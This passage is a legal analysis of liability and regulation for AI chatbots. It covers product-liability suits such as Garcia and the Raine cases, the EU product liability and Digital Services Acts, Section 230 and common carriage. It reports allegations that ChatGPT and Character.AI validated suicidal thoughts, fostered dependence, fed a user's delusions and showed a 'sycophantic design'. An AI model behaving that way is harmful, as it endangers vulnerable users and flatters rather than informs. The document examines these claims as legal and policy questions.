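Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, replies that the case is about a chatbot's words, however the plaintiff describes them. This objection is stronger for some of the alleged defects than for others. An age check works without anyone reading the conversation, but a character's stutter consists of words, so a court that calls the stutter a defect is judging what the character says.

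The company also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. The company could have raised the argument again later in the case.

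Many accounts of the ruling go further than the judge did. Akin Gump's headline, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), presents an open question as decided. Judge Conway did write in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but the dispute was about the users' rights. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court determined the chatbot to be a product, but omits her limit on which claims this covers. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* errs slightly in the other direction by describing the product question as open. Judge Conway answered it for claims about the app's design, on the facts as Garcia alleged them.

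The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits, so no jury considered the alleged defects and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

*Garcia* also bears on companies that supply models to others. Judge Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and had provided the computing power the app needed to run. Those allegations were enough for the claim against Google to continue.

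### The California cases against OpenAI

Character A.I. was built for conversation with fictional characters, so a court can examine its design with that use in mind. ChatGPT is a harder case, because distressed teenagers talk to the same system that other people use to write contracts and computer code.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson (2026), his family's law firm, his parents allege that the model GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for design defect, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive business practices. Several of these claims could proceed even if the court ruled that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

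In February 2026 the California Superior Court (2026) coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases, which puts them before one judge while each remains a separate lawsuit. The Raine family opposed the coordination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the original motion, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The National Law Review likens the coordination to tobacco and asbestos litigation, but the order covers only how the court will manage the cases.

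The cases have moved slowly since then. The court paused them until it had assigned a trial judge, Ethan Schulman. In August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible. No reported ruling in the coordinated cases had yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

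OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. The National Law Review reports that the company's filings in the coordinated cases describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made the argument to a federal court in Florida in October, in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those as well, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

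Different courts may well give different answers, even about the same events. One of the coordinated cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, also in San Francisco. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 the federal judge let that case continue alongside the state case.

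Some plaintiffs can avoid the question of whether an AI system is a product, because consumer protection statutes generally cover deceptive statements about services as well as products. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. These statutes are much less useful to a bereaved family whose complaint is about the system itself rather than its advertising.

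### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Hawley's office. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue under federal law, even over harm that occurred before the bill was enacted. The law firm thinks that allowing suits over earlier harm may be unfair to defendants.

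PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a developer would be liable: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, and the sale of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last sounds like strict liability in the traditional sense. The bill has not advanced. In August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed it as only introduced. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley again argued for product liability standards at a Senate hearing on 30 September.

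### The EU's choice

The EU already treats software as a product, as Hawley and Durbin want. Its new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, expressly defines products to include software. Under the recitals, which explain the articles, this covers AI systems, whether the software is stored on the customer's device or accessed over the internet. Calling ChatGPT a software-based service would therefore not help OpenAI in Europe. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that didn't mention software.

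The directive also drops the assumption that a product stays the same after sale. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. If the maker keeps control of the product, for instance because it can supply updates, the court considers the product's safety up to the time that control ends. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control.

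A developer that runs an assistant on its own computers keeps control of it, so the developer is responsible for even a newly installed model. A developer that publishes a model's weights and can't update other people's copies has probably lost control of those copies. If another company then substantially modifies the model, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

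The EU's position on information, however, is close to *Winter*. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product and give the content of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly in 2021, under the old directive, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. A column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

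A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify. Its maker could argue that the answer is information, like the column. The injured user could argue that the software's function is to produce answers and that it performed that function badly. The user's argument seems stronger, because a chatbot does little besides answer, and excluding all its answers would leave the decision to include AI systems with almost no effect. But no court has yet had to decide the question under the new rules.

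Some parts of the directive would also be easier for the user than US law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the user does not have to propose a better design. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the user has shown this to be likely. Compensation covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

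### What counts as a defect when a system can discuss anything

A US plaintiff who persuades a court that an assistant is a product still has to prove a defect. Most of the argument is about design, because the other two kinds of defect are harder to show. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's specifications, and a harmful answer rarely qualifies because the developer has no specifications for individual answers. An inadequate warning can also be a defect, but assistants already carry notices that they make mistakes, and a stronger notice might not have changed what a particular user did.

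The Restatement (Third) requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the risk while keeping the product's benefits. Few states have adopted this requirement in full, according to Sharkey. Florida's Supreme Court rejected it in 2015 in favour of asking what ordinary consumers expect. In California a plaintiff can either rely on consumers' expectations or show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Even where plaintiffs don't have to identify an alternative, a jury will find it hard to weigh a design's risks without one to compare it with.

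For a power saw, the alternative design might be a blade guard. An alternative is harder to find for a general assistant, because its ability to discuss anything produces both the benefit and the harm. A model that could not discuss suicide could not answer questions about it from a worried parent, a nurse revising for an exam or a teenager looking for help.

A missing crisis safeguard fits the test fairly well, because a developer can add one without preventing the assistant from discussing the subject. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, and a thousand involve someone at real risk. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 by mistake. If a flag only displays a crisis line and passes the conversation to a more cautious model, the users flagged by mistake lose very little. If it ends the conversation,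 they lose much more, and some of the users at real risk may be worse off too. The plaintiff therefore has to specify what the safeguard does after it flags a conversation, as well as what it detects.

OpenAI's own changes suggest that such designs are feasible. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that since late 2025 the company has added more links to crisis lines, reminders to take breaks, and routing of sensitive conversations to models with stronger safeguards. Under the California rule on later improvements, plaintiffs with strict liability claims may be able to show these changes to a jury. They would still have to prove that such a safeguard was possible earlier and would have made a difference to the person who died.

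Suppose a baker asks an AI assistant whether to open a second shop. It says yes, she signs a five-year lease, and she loses $80,000. To claim that the assistant was defectively designed, she would have to identify a better design, not just say that it should have given the right answer. Refusing all business questions would have avoided her loss, but it would also have denied other users good advice. A more accurate model might count as an alternative, but she would have to show that it would have answered her question differently without doing worse on others. Strict liability also usually covers injury and property damage, not financial loss alone, so she would have to rely on contract, misrepresentation or consumer law.

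Medical advice falls in between. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If his complaint is about one wrong answer, he will struggle to name an alternative, much as the baker does. If he can show that ChatGPT regularly fails to send people with his symptoms to a doctor, he has identified a missing safeguard, which an expert can test on thousands of invented patients. An alternative is even easier to name for the insulin calculation. An assistant that first asked how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers for this person would have answered six instead of eight, without being any less useful.

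The hardest claim in the California cases is that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", which leads it to please users and confirm what they already believe. An evaluator can measure how often a model endorses a delusion, and a developer can train it to do so less often. But an assistant is useful partly because it has some willingness to go along with the user, for example when a novelist wants help with a paranoid narrator. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI could have reduced the dangerous kind of agreement without losing too much of the useful kind.

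Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would relax the test. A plaintiff would not have to prove a reasonable alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This might help plaintiffs in an extreme case, such as a companion app for children with no safeguards. It would do little for plaintiffs suing over a general assistant, because the assistant's wide usefulness makes it hard to call the whole design unreasonable.

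### The makers' reply

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service has some basis, since users pay a subscription or nothing, receive no copy of the model and depend on the company to keep it running. But as Sharkey explains, courts exempted services mainly to protect professionals such as doctors and architects, who exercise judgement for a particular client. No human at OpenAI exercises such judgement for each answer. If the method of delivery decided the matter, the same model would be a product when a customer downloads the weights and a service when the customer uses it through an API.

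The argument from speech is stronger. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the US free-speech group FIRE, applies *Winter* to chatbots and points out that courts also rejected product claims over the game *Dungeons & Dragons* and violent video games. FIRE adds that an AI developer can't review every sentence in advance, as a newspaper can. If developers were liable for answers, they would use blunt methods and might block whole subjects, including the practical ones people find most useful. OpenAI makes a related point in the Florida State cases when it denies responsibility for the criminal use of factual information.

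This is a good reason to reject the baker's claim, and probably any claim that a single true statement was a defect. It is a much weaker reason to reject a claim over a missing age check or crisis line, because adding either would still let the system discuss any subject. FIRE also overstates the danger when it says the lawsuits seek to make developers liable for any conceivable harm. A plaintiff still has to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury.

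Beck and Deguire (2026), in *Toward a Framework for a Law of Electronic Intangibles Liability*, object to stretching product law to cover software and propose a separate set of rules. They worry mainly about how product law would treat technology that replaces fallible human decisions with safer automated ones. An assistant that prevents a hundred dosing errors and causes one would be an improvement, but its maker could be liable for the error it caused and would receive nothing for those it prevented. A jury that weighs risks and benefits can consider the prevented errors, so the worry applies mainly where courts rely on consumers' expectations alone. A legislature would also have to write the separate rules, and people are already bringing claims.

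Even if OpenAI persuades a court that its system is not a product, it will still face negligence claims. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they were in a position to control. A family suing for negligence has to prove what the company knew and why its precautions were unreasonable, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files.

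## Deciding whether it is a platform, a search engine or a network

Product liability law treats an assistant's developer as the maker of a product, while platform law and network law assume that a company passes on what other people send each other.

Platform law regulates the handling of other people's content at scale. YouTube doesn't make most of its videos, but it decides which to recommend, which to remove and which advertisements to run beside them. Legislators in the US and the EU gave such companies some protection from liability for what users post, and the EU has since added duties for the largest services. Network law regulates access to a channel, such as a telephone line, whose operator carries traffic without judging its content. A common carrier has to serve everyone partly because callers may have no other way to reach each other.

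A general assistant also passes on some content, such as web pages it quotes and things its users make and share. But it composes most of the text it shows people, and the legislators who wrote these laws did not have such an intermediary in mind.

### The legal test for a search engine

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) covers three kinds of "intermediary service". Mere conduits, such as internet access providers, transmit information. Caching services make temporary copies to speed up transmission. Hosting services store information that users provide, at the users' request. A hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, as Reddit does, is an online platform.

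Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in one language, by entering a query on any subject. The query can be a keyword, a phrase, a voice request or other input, and the results can be "in any format" in which someone can find information related to the request.

ChatGPT with web search easily meets most of this definition, since a prompt is an input and a paragraph with links is a format. Some publishers block ChatGPT from their pages, but Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that publishers use the same methods to block Google, which indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The definition's words "in principle" allow for such gaps. A recital in the EU AI Act also describes chatbots that search all websites and combine what they find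 into a single answer.

The term "intermediary service" is difficult to apply to ChatGPT. In an interview before the designation, law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT was a conduit, a cache or a host (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). Lorente and Gardhouse reply that search engines are hosts, because they store people's queries to improve and personalise results. This reading is strained, since people who type a query want an answer and hardly think of it as a request for storage. But it is equally strained for Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which the European Commission still designated as search engines in 2023, so the difficulty probably doesn't exempt ChatGPT either.

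### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to 31 March, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a higher figure, 185.6 million, for the six months to 30 September.

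The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, explains ChatGPT's classification in two sentences. It describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and therefore as a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* quotes the company as "preparing to meet" the extra requirements. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that both the Commission and OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine since 2024. The August designation only moved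 it to a higher tier.

In the upper tier, OpenAI has to assess and reduce the systemic risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must pay for an independent audit every year, give approved researchers access to data, publish a searchable record of its advertisements and report on content moderation twice a year. If it uses a system to recommend content, it has to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. The Commission can investigate the service and "any related system", in cooperation with the Irish regulator. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

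MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's announcement gives it as four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Article 33 of the DSA also sets a four-month period, so January is the date to use.

A service near the threshold has limited room to argue about how it counts its users. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a judgment of 14 October about Stripchat, a website that declared about 31 million users after excluding visitors who looked at one page and left. The Commission rejected that adjustment and used a figure of about 62 million. The court held that the DSA does not prescribe a counting method, and that the Commission may reject a provider's figures if it gives adequate reasons. The developers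 of other assistants will also have to decide which of their users count as search users, and the Commission can check their count.

### Conversations without a search

OpenAI's figures cover only people who used ChatGPT search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million a slice of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and add that most people experience ChatGPT through the chat itself, which doesn't necessarily search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT runs a search for 46% of queries. A large number of search users doesn't show that search is the main use, because someone who asks a hundred questions in a month and triggers one search still counts as a search user.

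The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without separating its functions. In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, law scholar Marco Bassini therefore considers it unsettled whether the duties cover only the search features or the whole service. There is precedent for the narrower reading because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. But while Snapchat users know whether a message is private, ChatGPT users often can't predict when a search will occur, because the system starts searches automatically, sometimes halfway through a conversation.

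The difference matters most for the harms that the families in the California cases allege. Suppose a 15-year-old in Lyon talks to ChatGPT about suicide for three months and nothing he writes triggers a search. On the narrow reading, OpenAI does not have to consider conversations like his when it assesses risks to minors and mental health. If he asks for the address of a clinic and ChatGPT looks it up, the assessment has to cover at least that answer.

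Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to avoid this result. Article 34(1) requires a provider to assess risks that arise from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. This argument has some merit, but it somewhat reverses the relationship between search and chat. The related systems mentioned in Article 34, such as those that recommend content or select advertisements, support the designated service, whereas in ChatGPT search is a tool that the chat function calls. A simpler argument relies on the design or functioning of the service itself. The same model decides whether to search, chooses the sources and writes the answer, so OpenAI can't assess the design of its search engine without assessing the model. That assessment would cover the model's general behaviour, such as a tendency to agree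 with users, though perhaps not every feature of the chat service.

The Commission took a similar position in October 2025, when it told Jahangir that a large language model could fall under the DSA if a company integrated it into a designated service. The Commission has not yet had to apply that position to OpenAI, and no court has considered it.

### Reading the definition by function

Some scholars would go further and apply Article 3(j) according to what a service does for its users. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), by Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, argued for designation six months before it happened. Its reasons were that people use chatbots to find information on the web, that the definition leaves the format of results open, and that the Commission had already taken a functional approach to the word "provider" when it fined the social network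 X €120 million in December 2025. It also made the economic argument that users who read an answer rarely visit the pages behind it, citing one measurement in which people clicked through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. A risk assessment would make OpenAI examine how this affects news publishers.

The argument from wording is good when applied to a chatbot that searches. The economic argument adds less than Schaal and colleagues suppose, because they treat systemic risk as a condition for designation. Under the DSA, a service that meets the definition and has 45 million users can be designated first, and its provider then has to look for the risks. They cite cost estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million to €260 million a year, and acknowledge that such costs could discourage new competitors.

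Lorente and Gardhouse extend the functional reading to ChatGPT without web access. A model trained on much of the internet can answer questions on any subject, and they argue that its internal representations work much like a search engine's index. This goes too far, because a user who consults a model offline is not searching websites. The AI Act's recital does not support the extension either, since it describes chatbots that perform searches. Counting active users would also be difficult, because Article 3(q) defines them as people who have submitted a query to a search engine and seen information that it has indexed and presented. Lorente and Gardhouse have a better argument for counting every user of ChatGPT as OpenAI now offers it, since all users have access to search and the system decides when to use it.

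### ChatGPT as both search engine and platform

The word "hybrid" has two meanings in this debate. The Commission uses it to mean that ChatGPT combines chat with search. Lorente and Gardhouse propose treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and online platform, so that OpenAI would have to assess the risks typical of each.

A platform spreads what its users provide, whereas ChatGPT's answers come from the model. Hacker and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept it for the answers. They base their case for treating ChatGPT as a platform on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users create by adding instructions and documents. OpenAI stores these at the user's request, and users can publish them in a directory that other users can search. This arrangement looks like an online platform, in the same way as an app store. Prompts are a weaker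 basis because, although OpenAI stores them, they are private unless the user shares a link. The DSA requires that information be available to a potentially unlimited number of people.

The DSA gives online platforms several duties that do not apply to a service that is only a search engine. Platforms that minors can use must take appropriate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Platforms also may not use deceptive interface designs, and they must let users challenge moderation decisions through an internal complaints process. OpenAI already offers users a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services, so it seems to accept that it hosts something. But the platform label might bring only the custom GPT directory, a small part of ChatGPT, under the platform rules. OpenAI has not published the directory's user numbers, so outsiders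 cannot tell whether it is large enough for the top tier.

Intermediary status can also protect a company. Under the DSA, a host isn't liable for users' content as long as it doesn't know that the content is illegal. Bassini observes that this scheme assumes that the company is neutral towards material that others produce. The protection covers information that a user provided, so it should not extend to a model's answers, even if the developer argues that its designation makes it a neutral intermediary for them. An EU court could therefore treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA and as a defective product under the new product liability directive.

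### Duties designed for ranked lists

A conventional search engine ranks links, and several of the DSA's duties are easiest to apply to rankings. Article 38 requires a provider that uses a recommender system to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Google can do this by offering the same results to everyone who types the same words. When ChatGPT searches, an algorithm chooses which pages to read and cite, but the user sees a single answer with no visible ranking.

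Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, should count as profiling. OpenAI might then comply with profiling rules by letting users turn memory off. But even with memory off, a user may mention a job, an illness and a political opinion in a single conversation, and the system will use all three in its next answer. Ignoring them would make the assistant much less useful, so a sensible rule would probably treat what a person says in the current conversation as part of the query.

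Article 39, on advertising, is more promising. On 24 August OpenAI began showing advertisements to users of its free and cheapest tiers in 31 European markets. The advertisements appear below answers and are matched to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. Article 39 requires the public record of advertisements to include the main parameters an advertiser used to reach particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints, which would reveal, for example, whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about symptoms of depression. OpenAI could reply that a hint selects a topic and not a group of people, but there is little difference between the two when people are describing their symptoms.

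A provider must complete a risk assessment every year and also before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May, a law firm, expects this to be demanding for generative AI because models and features change so often. If each new model counts as such a function, the assessments could become almost continuous. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law whom Jahangir also interviewed, asks whether researchers' access might extend to training data or even weights where these are necessary to understand a systemic risk. The DSA lets a provider object on grounds of trade secrets and security, and OpenAI would surely object to sharing the weights.

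### Section 230 and text that a model composes

US federal law has no equivalent of these duties. Its main rule for platforms is a defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta, Facebook's owner.

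The defence covers an assistant's output only if the information came from "another" information content provider. The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company that is only partly responsible for a post can therefore lose the defence, so courts ask whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's defamatory post has not made a material contribution. A model that answers a question about a real person with a false claim that they have a criminal conviction, when no one else supplied that claim, appears to have created all of the unlawful content.

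The closest ruling so far is in *Bouck v. Meta*, in which people who had lost money in a Chinese penny-stock fraud sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates new promotional text and images from an advertiser's message. On 24 March 2026 a federal court in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge reasoned that Meta had created the new language, even though the fraudsters supplied the inspiration. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), one way to read the ruling is that the defence covers material a model repeats word for word but not what it newly creates.

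The same judge decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day and reached the opposite result. The fraud was similar, but the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudsters' advertisements. Section 230 barred that claim because the fraudsters alone had written the false statements. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same district court held that X did not lose its Section 230 defence by using generative AI to moderate content.

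Applied to an assistant, this line would give different results for different answers.

| What the assistant does | Who supplied the unlawful part | Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a defamatory sentence from a web page and links to it | The page's author | Probably available, as for a search result |
| Corrects the grammar of a user's own defamatory post | The user | Probably available |
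| Turns "promise huge weekly returns" into new false advertising claims | The user and the model | Unavailable on the facts alleged in *Bouck* |
| Summarises an accurate article and adds a crime that it doesn't mention | The model | Probably unavailable |

Developers have a serious argument that users should bear responsibility for a system's output, because it depends entirely on their instructions. GZERO Media attributes this view to Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the trade group Chamber of Progress. The National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* makes a similar point about advertising tools. Courts call a tool neutral if it works the same way for lawful and unlawful users, and a generative tool does. The argument is persuasive when the user dictates the lie, but it fails when someone asks an innocent question and receives an invented accusation, because that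 user contributed nothing unlawful for the tool to be neutral about.

*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. It comes from one trial judge, at the same early stage as the ruling in *Garcia*. In June the court dismissed the case because federal securities law bars such suits under state law when they rest on the defendant's own false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had avoided one defence by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements, but that argument brought their claims under the securities-law bar.

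Most suits over chatbots have avoided Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that they mainly concern product design, negligence and defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over false statements ChatGPT made about a radio host, partly because its warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports a different outcome in Delaware, where Judge Meghan Adams ruled on 24 July that Robby Starbuck could sue Google over an earlier chatbot, Bard, that allegedly accused him of sexual assault. She found that ordinary defamation law was enough to decide whether the case could begin.

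The defence is also weaker than it was. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Techdirt, a technology blog that has long defended the law, argues that its real value was in ending weak cases before they became expensive. A developer that might eventually win under Section 230 may now have to pay for much more of the lawsuit first.

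### Common carriage

If an assistant writes too much of its own output to be a platform, it is even less like a telephone line. The US Communications Act defines telecommunications as transmission between points the user chooses, of information the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". People use an assistant because it changes what they send. The Act separately defines an "information service", which covers a capability for generating, transforming or retrieving information over telecommunications. This definition fits ChatGPT quite well, although Congress wrote it in 1996. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can't impose common carriage on information services.

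The FCC is also unlikely to get around the definition. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that even broadband internet access is an information service, relying on *Loper Bright* to reject the FCC's contrary reading. If the company that connects a home to the internet isn't a common carrier, a website reached through that connection is unlikely to be one.

State legislatures and courts could apply the older common law, under which ferries, inns and railways had to serve the public because they offered their services to everyone. An assistant's developer arguably does the same, since almost anyone with an email address can open an account. But the developer reserves the right in its terms to refuse service, and under the traditional test a business that chooses its customers is not a common carrier. The test is somewhat circular, because a company can avoid the duty to serve everyone by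 turning some customers away.

Treating AI assistants as common carriers also faces a constitutional obstacle. Texas declared in 2021 that large social media platforms were common carriers and restricted their power to remove posts for the views they expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects selecting and arranging other people's posts as expressive activity. An assistant also generates text of its own. If courts decide that this output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*, a law that forced developers to produce particular answers would be harder to defend than the Texas law.

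### Utility-style rules for a concentrated market

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman instead ask where customers lack alternatives, so they don't have to show that an assistant transmits anything. They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The lower layers are very expensive to enter and have few suppliers, and some companies operate in several layers at once. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore borrow from the law of railways, electricity and telephones. A non-discrimination rule would require a supplier to offer similar customers similar terms. Structural separation would stop a company from competing with the businesses that depend on it, for example by preventing a cloud provider from owning a model developer. They also support publicly provided computing and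 models.

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding application Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models. One of Anthropic's founders explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers wanted Claude, and Windsurf had done nothing to Anthropic except attract a rival's interest. A non-discrimination rule would have required Anthropic to justify the decision on grounds other than competition, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

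Whether this justifies a utility rule depends on what alternatives customers have. Windsurf could still offer models from other developers, including those with published weights, whereas a household has only one set of water pipes. The case for a utility rule is stronger for advanced chips and large cloud providers than for models. An entrant in those markets needs billions of dollars before it can serve a customer, while customers can often replace a model by changing a few lines of code. The case for models would become stronger if one developer moved far ahead of the others.

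The EU already applies rules of this kind, and AI assistants currently benefit from them. Its Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI assistants access to features of its Android phone software, including voice activation and permission to act inside other apps. Google must also share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Google has appealed against both decisions.

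OpenAI could eventually face such duties itself. The Digital Markets Act's list of regulated services doesn't include generative AI, but it does include search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider a gatekeeper designation far-fetched. Designation is probably not imminent, because a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper only if it exceeds the user thresholds in each of three financial years, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT search only in October 2024. However, the Commission can also designate a company after a market investigation.

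### Switching under the EU Data Act

Customers who can easily switch providers have less need for a duty to serve. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, tries to make switching easier for users of "data processing services", chiefly cloud computing. Providers may require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within a further 30 days. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for it.

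The definition, which doesn't mention AI, covers digital services that give a customer on-demand network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources, available quickly and with little involvement from the provider. Renting processors to run a model clearly qualifies. API access to a developer's own model probably does too, because the customer draws on shared computers and pays according to use. Selling answers rather than computing resources doesn't seem to exclude the developer, because the Act's recitals expressly include software that people use as an online service, which would cover an online accounting program. On that reasoning, an assistant sold to businesses is also covered, unless the provider has custom-built most of its main features for one customer.

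Coverage would make switching less complete than the term suggests. Suppose the insurance broker with 60 staff has used one assistant for two years and wants to change to another. It can take its conversations, uploaded documents and other data generated by its use, in a common machine-readable format. It can't take the developer's weights, which are a trade secret. If it has paid to fine-tune the model, it can take the training examples it supplied, but probably not the altered weights.

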